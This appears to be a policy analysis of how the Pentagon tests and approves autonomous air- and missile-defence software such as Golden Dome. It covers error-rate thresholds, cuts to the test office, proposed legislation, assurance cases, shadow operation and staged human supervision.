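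The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, but does not define the phrase. "Sufficient confidence" could mean 299 trials without a failure or about three million, depending on the failure rate that officials want to rule out. Two officials could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results and both comply with the directive.

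The directive's definition of failure covers both wrongful engagements and missed threats. Officials have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and the directive explicitly rules out making a weapon safe by never letting it fire. It also ties the testing standard to the possible consequences of a mistake. This is close to weighing the harm from a wrongful engagement against the harm from a missed threat, but the directive gives no values for either.

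A single maximum error rate would not suit every weapon, because an interceptor aimed at warheads in space can reasonably fire on weaker evidence than a laser beside an airport. But the directive does not require each programme to state its own maximum error rates before testing begins, though it could.

Numerical thresholds may exist elsewhere. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Emil Michael now holds that post, which also makes him one of the three officials who approve weapons before formal development. He has argued publicly that autonomous interception in space carries little risk. He may still require strong evidence, but a published threshold would let others check whether the evidence meets it.

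Another gap is that officials who reviewed each weapon alone might approve every part of the network without anyone judging the whole. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit Golden Dome, because many faults appear only when separately built parts exchange information.

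### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so some of the directive's 2023 requirements may have changed.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, with publication "where appropriate". Those methods could specify how much evidence a weapon needs. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, but gives no number.

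Regular reviews are reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, but a fast rewrite could weaken the rules. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a revision would compress testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgement. According to a summary from his office, he also asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops.

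Hegseth has since put more pressure on reviewers of weapons against small drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that he told them in a memo dated 28 September to treat delays in approval as operational risks. The memo covered safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies. A corrected version followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

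Slow approval can do harm. At Langley in 2023, drones returned night after night while nobody had the authority to act. The task force will also collect technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews, which could make those reviews better as well as faster. But the rule draws attention only to the harm from delay. A reviewer who asks for another month of tests now creates a record of that possible harm. Unless the record also includes the harm the tests might prevent, the reviewer has a reason to approve the weapon sooner.

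### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The directive gives an important role to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reported many of the faults in the Army's air-defence command system and the gaps in missile-defence simulations. The office approves operational test plans for major weapons and judges whether testing was realistic enough. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of failures, including those of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. The office reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress, so it does not answer to the programmes it judges.

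On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. By then the cyber team had nine of its former ten positions, but the land warfare team had only five of its former 19.

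The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office had about three listed programmes per civilian position before the cuts, nearly six just after them and just under four in January 2026. These averages understate the workload of the officers who assess weapons, because the positions include managers and administrative staff. The officers told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

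Removing a weapon from the list does not cancel its tests, but the armed service that wants the weapon may be left to judge the results. The office's staff also worried that the services might use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing weapons, to avoid some testing. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route.

The Pentagon said the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. Some overlap is plausible, because the services run their own operational tests, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But it also found that the office had less capacity for oversight. A work stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. By May 2026 the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to a letter released by Senator Warren's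 office (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent the letter on 12 August. It says the office went from 126 civilian positions to 30 and cites GAO's review, but the table in that review starts from 89. The two starting figures may cover different groups of staff. The cut was severe on either count, but the letter does not mention that the number later rose to 45.

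Soon after Hegseth's order, CNN reported, citing unnamed officials, that the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome's testing had helped prompt the cuts, but the order attributed them to redundancy and cost. Anonymous accounts cannot establish Hegseth's motive, and the office might have faced cuts anyway in wider reductions at the Pentagon.

Warren and Norcross also objected that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. They argue that Congress has always intended the public to see such reports, and they cite a law that requires an unclassified version whenever a report is classified or restricted. The passage they quote requires the office to send that version to Congress, so it is less clear that the law requires the office to keep old reports online. According to Terrill, the Pentagon defends the staff cuts as a way to save money, but that would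 hardly explain removing reports already written and published.

### What Congress has required and proposed

In 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the test office to oversee an assessment of Golden Dome, so concern about testing the system was not limited to the president's opponents. The Senate's annual defence bill included the instruction, but the version that the House had passed contained no similar language (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Panel Wants Embattled Test Office To Evaluate Golden Dome*, 2025).

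Section 904 of the final law, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. It also covers contracts with outside research centres that support the office. Yet the next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

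The committee's draft for fiscal year 2027, completed on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law and give the same office the added responsibility of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. While tightening the rules, the draft also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Much of the language came from Democratic senators, and the Republican majority accepted it.

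Two of its proposals would help supply the missing data on supervision. Weapons would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Analysts could then count the times a crew stopped a wrongful shot, which accident reports usually leave out. To calculate an error rate, they would also need records of the harmless tracks that the software handled correctly.

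The draft spells out "human judgment" by requiring supervision, a way to stop the weapon and a fail-safe that allows manual control. But a supervisor might still lack the time or information to use these controls. The draft would also ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. That ban would not stop Golden Dome from automatically firing conventional interceptors at nuclear missiles, because it covers only the launch of nuclear weapons.

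### British policy and the UN talks

Britain also allows for defensive weapons that fire faster than a person could react. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy says constant human supervision may sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, and gives the example of protecting a Royal Navy ship from hypersonic weapons. People can exercise control earlier, for instance by limiting how the system operates. Like the American directive, the policy gives no acceptable error rate.

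Much less is public about how Israel approved Iron Dome's automatic functions. Israel has more combat experience with such software than almost any other country, but outsiders cannot tell what standard its officials used.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block a result. The United States and Russia have resisted a new binding treaty.

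The group's drafts from 2024 and 2025 define an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage a target without human intervention. On a plain reading, that includes a missile-defence network in its automatic setting. The drafts would not ban such a network outright, but they would require states to keep weapons within the laws of war, partly by limiting the weapons' targets, the area they cover and how long they operate.

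The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants firmer rules. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It recommended limits on other autonomous weapons, such as using them only against objects that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present. A ship's defences on the open sea could meet those conditions, but a network firing at low-flying objects over a city would have difficulty meeting the second. Neither the drafts nor the Red Cross proposes a maximum error rate.

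### Secrecy and independent checking

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some test results secret, because any detailed account of a weakness is useful to an enemy as well as to an independent engineer. If the Pentagon published which kinds of missile its software most often mistook for harmless aircraft, an engineer could see that the software was not ready, but an enemy could also build or fly its missiles to exploit the mistake.

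Governments usually give independent testers access to secret data. They can withhold some recordings from the developers, so that nobody trains the software to pass the test, and they can report to Congress in a classified document. The arrangement works only if the testers have enough staff, data and secure rooms. GAO found that reductions in secure workspace had made it harder for the Pentagon's test office to oversee classified programmes. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, since the office relies on one run by a contractor.

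Secrecy is a weaker reason for withdrawing the annual reports, because officials had already judged them safe to publish. An enemy might learn more from many harmless details together than from any one of them, but the reports also let engineers, journalists and members of Congress who lacked access to classified results compare the Pentagon's claims with its testers' findings.

Some test results are less sensitive than others. Suppose testers reported that one version of the software had assessed three million recorded airliner flights and wrongly decided to fire at two of them. The public would learn roughly how much danger the software posed to ordinary flights. The report would reveal little about how to get a missile past the network, although a very low error rate might suggest to an enemy that the software requires strong evidence before it fires. The rate at which it missed each type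 of missile could stay secret, as long as independent testers had checked it.

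## What evidence would justify limited autonomy

Suppose testers report that one version of the software assessed three million recorded airliner flights and wrongly decided to fire at two. An official deciding whether to connect that version to a weapon would also need to know whether the recordings resemble the traffic near the battery and whether engineers plan to change the software soon. Engineers in hazardous industries such as nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them.

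### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

A claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why their observations support a claim about the system in use.

A test on 30,000 recorded helicopter flights that produced no wrong decisions to fire might support the claim that software at a certain base will make that error with fewer than one in 10,000 helicopters. Anyone making the claim must also show that the recordings cover similar helicopters, that the base's radar would have recorded them in the same way, and that the software will stay the same. If half the recordings came from another type of radar, the test result would still be accurate, but it would support the claim less well.

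*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only an appearance of assurance. The August review concerns AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which such agents would scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

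The reviewers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions that the practices make about the system under test, and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

The review excludes classical machine learning, which covers most of the classifiers an air-defence network would use, but some of the review's findings still apply to them. The table's first two columns summarise the review, and the third covers a network whose classifier stays fixed between updates.

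| What testers usually assume | How an AI agent weakens it | A network with a fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| They can describe the range of behaviour in advance | It makes up its own sequence of actions | Mostly holds, because the classifier picks from a fixed list of labels |
| They know what inputs will arrive | It chooses which sources to consult | Holds for the format, but the enemy chooses what to fly |
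| The connected equipment stays the same | It can use new tools and bring in other agents | Fails when new sensors or weapons join |
| Repeated trials are comparable | Small differences grow over many steps | Mostly holds for the classifier, less so for the timing of messages |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour without an update | Fails when traffic or tactics change |
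| The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its own priorities | Holds unless the firing threshold moves with the threat |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other freely worded messages | Weak, because errors spread through shared tracks |
| A supervisor can step in | It is fast, opaque and changeable | Weak when crews have only seconds |

A fixed classifier is therefore easier to test than an agent, but the network around it has several of the same problems. If the Pentagon used agents to plan engagements or combine reports, the whole review would apply to that part of the network.

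Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. Narrower claims are possible if the methods for testing them mature. For example, instead of claiming that a network identifies threats reliably, testers could claim that a particular version, using a particular radar, wrongly fires at fewer than one in 10,000 helicopters inside a particular zone. Testers can at least say what result would refute the narrower claim.

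The conclusion seems sound, but the review has limits. Classified programmes may use better methods than the public documents describe. The reviewers mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and did not test any agents. They identified the problem of human supervision but did not assess solutions.

### Limits to set before testing

The operating envelope is the set of places, targets and conditions within which a system may act on its own. Its limits have to be based on things the equipment can measure, such as position, height and speed. "Hostile drones only" does not work as a limit, because the software itself has to decide whether a drone is hostile.

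A narrow envelope lets testers concentrate on the cases that will occur and discourages commanders from relying on a record from somewhere else. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone video, illustrates the risk of relying on such a record. According to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, Maven had 400 people labelling data and was useful in the deserts of Africa and the Middle East. Repeating that success elsewhere would have taken more work, even with the same models and sensors.

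Makers of driverless cars also define envelopes, by type of road, weather and speed. Richard and colleagues think defining them is harder in war because an adversary is trying to disrupt the plan. An enemy who learns where the envelope ends can operate just outside it, so commanders also need a plan for threats there.

Once officials have fixed the envelope, they can estimate the mix of traffic and the harm from each kind of mistake, and then set error limits. They need separate limits for crewed aircraft, friendly drones and missed threats, because one average could hide a high error rate for the rarest group. They should set these limits before seeing any results. A system that meets them may still not improve the defence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a component may not reflect how well a system performs in operation. A classifier could become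 more accurate but too slow to answer in time.

The next safeguard is test data that developers never see. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires this for AI-enabled systems and names the missile defence system as one it covers. Developers and testers may share an ordinary test set, but testers must keep a second, independent set to themselves. This set must share no examples with the other sets, must include some examples unlike the training data, and should grow over time.

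These rules are good, and they can reveal software that has merely learned its training examples, but they have two important gaps. The manual allows the independent set to contain real data, synthetic data or both, so testers could keep the set secret from developers but generate it with the same simulator used for the training data. The test would then miss any mistake in that simulator. The manual also focuses on models trained with labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

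### Running the software without a weapon

In shadow operation, software runs on live data and testers record its decisions, but it cannot fire. This exposes it to the base's real radar faults, late messages and odd flight paths, which an archive may leave out. Shadow operation is probably the best way to measure how often the software would fire at ordinary traffic.

Testers still have to find out what each object was. They should also hide the software's decisions from the crew, who might otherwise follow them, so that the two sets of decisions stay independent. Shadow operation cannot show what would happen after a shot, such as whether the software would mistake debris for a new target. It also reveals little about missed threats if nobody attacks.

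Rocketry offers a precedent for letting software make a destructive decision. Safety officers have long watched launches and destroyed rockets that veered off course. Bull and Lanzi, in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, describe a NASA system that makes this decision on board, using rules that people agree on before the flight. It can replace the officer-based system or run alongside it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that developers of a later unit of this kind expected the work to take a year, but it took four years, hundreds of mandatory tests and several test flights.

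NASA has separate guidelines for certifying such software on rockets that carry people. A good record with cargo does not prove the software is safe with a crew aboard, because the harm from a mistake is much greater.

The rocket precedent shows that limited autonomy can be justified, but the task was easier than air defence. The software is set up for a known rocket with a planned flight path, and nobody is trying to deceive it. An air-defence network has to identify objects that may transmit no information about themselves.

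After shadow operation, commanders can release the software in stages. It might first recommend shots, then fire only after a person approves, and later start some engagements itself while a person watches. Commanders could also begin with one base or one type of target, or let the software jam drones before allowing it to shoot at them. Each stage limits the harm from mistakes that earlier tests missed. But a stage with few shots produces little evidence, and commanders may begin with easy cases whose results do not carry over to harder ones.

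Commanders should decide in advance what results would justify the next stage, because a crew's growing comfort is a poor guide. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 hours of test flights by an aircraft that could fly itself. Two pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings and estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment. Their estimated trust rose during long, smooth flights and fell after a sudden nose-down movement, even a safe one. Only five people gave estimates, and they did so after the flights, but the results suggest that a crew may judge a system more by how smoothly it behaves than by how rarely it fails.

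### A simple check that can block a shot

A separate check can stop the weapon even when the classifier reports high confidence. It might block any shot outside a set area, or any shot while a friendly aircraft is landing. If the rule is simple, engineers can test nearly every case and sometimes prove that the program follows it.

Such a check can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a government will accept one wrongful engagement per million harmless aircraft. Showing that the classifier alone meets this limit takes about three million trials. If the classifier wrongly decides to fire at one harmless aircraft in 1,000, and the check fails to block one wrongful shot in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million. Testers need only about 3,000 trials of each component to show these rates.

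The saving depends on the classifier and the check failing independently, which the 6,000 trials do not establish. If a shared fault, such as a misaligned radar, makes both fail for one aircraft in 100,000, the combined failure rate is 11 times the limit. The check should therefore use a different source of information from the classifier, such as controllers' flight lists.

NASA tested a similar design for small drones in simulation and in flight (Ancel, 2022). When an independent monitor detects rising risk, the automation can switch the drone to a safer mode and inform the remote pilot. A drone can usually land early safely, but a weapon has no equally safe fallback, because holding fire may let a missile through.

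### Keeping the evidence up to date

Even a thorough test shows only how a system performed in the past. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and occasionally feeding it a sample of live data. If its outputs begin to differ from those of the system in service, that system has changed.

With a fixed classifier, comparing the two copies would reveal an unrecorded change or the combined effect of many updates. It would not reveal a change in what the classifier encounters, because both copies would make the same mistake, such as classifying a new drone as a bird. Monitoring therefore also needs to cover the incoming tracks, and analysts need to compare the software's answers with wreckage and other reliable evidence. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline, so it needs a fixed reference as well. Richard and colleagues say nobody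 has established how large a change should trigger a new approval.

US regulators can approve a limited range of changes to a medical device in advance. Officials could similarly let engineers add a newly identified drone to an air-defence classifier, provided the new version passes all the earlier tests and a new one. Lowering the firing threshold would need a new approval.

Approval should also have an expiry date and a named official responsible for renewing it. It might last a year, but end sooner if the base changes its radar or an unfamiliar type of drone becomes common. Any fixed date is partly arbitrary, since tactics can change in a week, and it could fall in the middle of a war. Officials therefore need to decide beforehand what happens at expiry. Returning to human approval of each shot would usually be better than switching off the defence.

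Incident reports provide the evidence for renewal. *Decisions without deciders*, an August 2026 article in The Space Review, proposes three basic records for each automated decision: what the system observed and how confident it was, which options it considered and how it scored them, and which version of the model was running. It also recommends recording the authority for the action. With these records, investigators could tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. The article warns against using a second model to explain the decision afterwards, because the explanation may be plausible but untrue.

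Records cannot help if nobody notices a mistake. If software ignores a drone that later crashes in a field, there may be no incident to report. Reviewers should also check a random sample of decisions that seemed uneventful.

### Two cases

The same steps lead to very different results for a small base and a national network. The table compares a base that intercepts small drones inside a closed air zone with a network that intercepts missiles during powered ascent (the boost phase).

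| | Base with a closed air zone | National network during powered ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Small drones inside a zone that controllers have cleared of crewed aircraft | Missiles heading for the country before their engines stop |
| Claim about wrongful engagements | It will almost never fire at a helicopter or friendly drone | It will almost never fire at a space rocket, a missile test or a false track |
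| Evidence for that claim | Shadow operation on the base's own traffic, plus staged flights | Satellite recordings of launches, none of them a nuclear attack |
| Claim about missed threats | It will recognise and stop most attack drones | It will recognise and reach most missiles in time |
| Evidence for that claim | Flights by target drones, and recordings from Ukraine | Ground tests of interceptor parts, with flight tests due to begin in 2027 |
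| Main gaps | New drones and unannounced helicopters | Real attacks, interceptions from orbit and time for a second check |
| Independent check | A lock that controllers operate | Launch notices and a second type of sensor |
| Autonomy the evidence could support | The software starts engagements inside the zone and a person can stop them | Automatic warning and planning, with firing decisions only in shadow operation |

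### The base with a closed air zone

Suppose the base has 20 helicopter flights a day. Testers need about 30,000 flights without a wrongful decision to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. That would take one base about four years of shadow operation, but ten similar bases could do it in five months.

An error rate of one in 10,000 would still be too high, because it would mean a wrongful decision about every 16 months at each base. The base therefore needs a lock that prevents automatic firing whenever controllers know of a crewed aircraft in the zone. If the lock independently stops 99% of the mistakes, the interval rises to about 137 years. The lock could fail if a rescue helicopter enters unannounced, so testers should stage such cases.

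The base can test for missed threats by flying its own target drones. If the software detects all of 299 realistic targets, a miss rate of 1% or more is unlikely, but only for drones like those in the test. The recordings from Ukraine contain no airliners, which matters little in a zone without any, so they are more useful here than for a national network. The base would still need recordings from its own radar.

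This evidence could justify letting the software start engagements by itself, with a person on the loop. The software should pass doubtful tracks to that person and require approval for any engagement outside the zone or while the lock is on.

The arrangement would have addressed Langley's lack of authority to act against the drones. Falling debris could still have hurt people living near the base, so the choice of weapon would have mattered. Tower 22 would have been a harder case because the attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning. Friendly drones could return by an agreed route at an agreed time, but an enemy who learned both could do the same, so the base would need another way to recognise its own drones.

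### Interception during powered ascent

The network has much less evidence, and only about three minutes to decide and intercept.

Suppose satellites see 400 space launches and missile tests a year, and a government will accept no more than one wrongful decision per century, or one in 40,000 launches. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit would take 120,000 launches without a mistake, or 300 years of shadow operation.

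Archived recordings could help, but they would not provide enough evidence. If developers had held back good recordings of 3,000 past launches for testing and the software handled all of them correctly, testers could rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 or more. At 400 launches a year, software with a failure rate just below that could still make a wrongful decision about every two and a half years.

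The network would therefore have to rely heavily on independent checks. It could hold fire on a launch that another country had announced, although an attacker could falsely announce a space launch. It could also require confirmation from a second type of sensor, but that sensor would have to detect the missile within the same few minutes.

Evidence that the interceptors work is also at an early stage. At the next milestone, contractors must show that they can launch an interceptor to a chosen place in space, according to the Arms Control Association. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman expect to demonstrate their technology in orbit by the end of 2027, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome has first operational site and completed two tests* (2026). Those flights may show that an interceptor can reach the right place, but they would not test whether software can tell an attack from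 a space launch.

The integrated Golden Dome tests leave the same gap. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* quotes General Guetlein on a recent test with real hardware: "we shot down everything that we put in the air". This is encouraging evidence about missed threats. But if he meant it literally, the testers put up nothing that the software was supposed to leave alone, so the test could not show whether it would fire at such objects by mistake.

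The evidence could now support automatic detection, warning and planning, with the software's firing decisions recorded but not carried out. A limited firing role might be justified later. For example, national leaders could first confirm an attack through a separate system, then let the software fire for an hour at further launches from a named region. Most launches from there would then probably be hostile, so the software could fire on weaker evidence.

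This arrangement has a serious drawback, because the first missiles would escape the orbital interceptors and later layers would have to stop them. It would not help against a single missile. Daniel Karbler, the retired general, told the CSIS panel that the United States must prepare for such a "rogue shot", perhaps from an adversary testing American resolve.

### Rules written and rehearsed in advance

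Gopalaswamy and Dant, who objected that General Guetlein had not said who would control the shift toward automation, argue in their October 2026 article that people must write and rehearse the rules for increasing automation long before a crisis. They ask which engagements the system would not carry out, and what it would do with a track that looks like both a launch and debris. They compare these questions with those of nuclear command, which governments settled through doctrine and law rather than software.

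The rule for changing the level of automation belongs in the assurance case. A classifier may meet its error limits at one setting and fail them at another, so testers need to know which settings are possible and what triggers each one. A usable rule would name the officials who can raise the level of automation, the evidence they need, the region and weapons the rule covers, and when it expires. Legal approval of the weapon would not supply these details by itself.

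Exercises could then test the rule. Staff could feed the network a false mass attack like the one in 1979 and check that automation stayed at its peacetime level. They could also cut communications just as officials were about to approve a change. These exercises can show whether people know the rule and whether messages arrive, but they are less informative about how people would behave in a real attack, because participants usually know that nobody is in danger. An adversary may also find a trigger that the exercises never covered.

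### The cost of waiting

Delay is also dangerous, because an attack could come while testers are still collecting evidence and kill people whom an imperfect system would have saved. Guetlein made the official case for speed in his *Opening Statement* to the Senate Armed Services Committee, arguing that every sensor, interceptor and communications path improves the country's defence and adds to an attacker's doubts. Gopalaswamy and Dant also support the fast schedule. They do not see written rules as a reason to slow down, because they say agencies could buy what the decision layer lacks through existing contracts.

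A rough calculation shows when the objection is strongest. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a single-missile attack that would kill 100,000 people, and automatic firing would raise the chance of stopping it by 50 percentage points. Each year without automatic firing would then lead to 50 more deaths on average. Suppose also that a wrongful shot at another country's rocket has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills ten million. One such shot would cause 100,000 deaths on average, so automatic firing would save lives overall only if the chance of a wrongful shot is below one in 2,000 a year.

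These numbers are invented, and a higher risk of attack would justify accepting more risk from the software. But no realistic period of shadow operation could confirm that the yearly chance of a mistake is as low as one in 2,000, since that would take about 6,000 years without a mistake. The case for early release would have to depend on the independent checks and on officials' judgement about the danger of attack.

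The choice is easier for the drone base. Five months of shadow operation does little harm if people can approve shots in the meantime. A base under frequent attack could reasonably accept a shorter trial, because an outpost like Tower 22 has more to lose by waiting than a quiet base at home.

Human approval might take too long to allow interception during powered ascent, so delaying autonomy could eventually leave the United States with no defence in that phase. The delay does not reduce protection yet, because the country has no working interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon could now run the decision software in shadow operation on data from US warning satellites, which already observe launches around the world.
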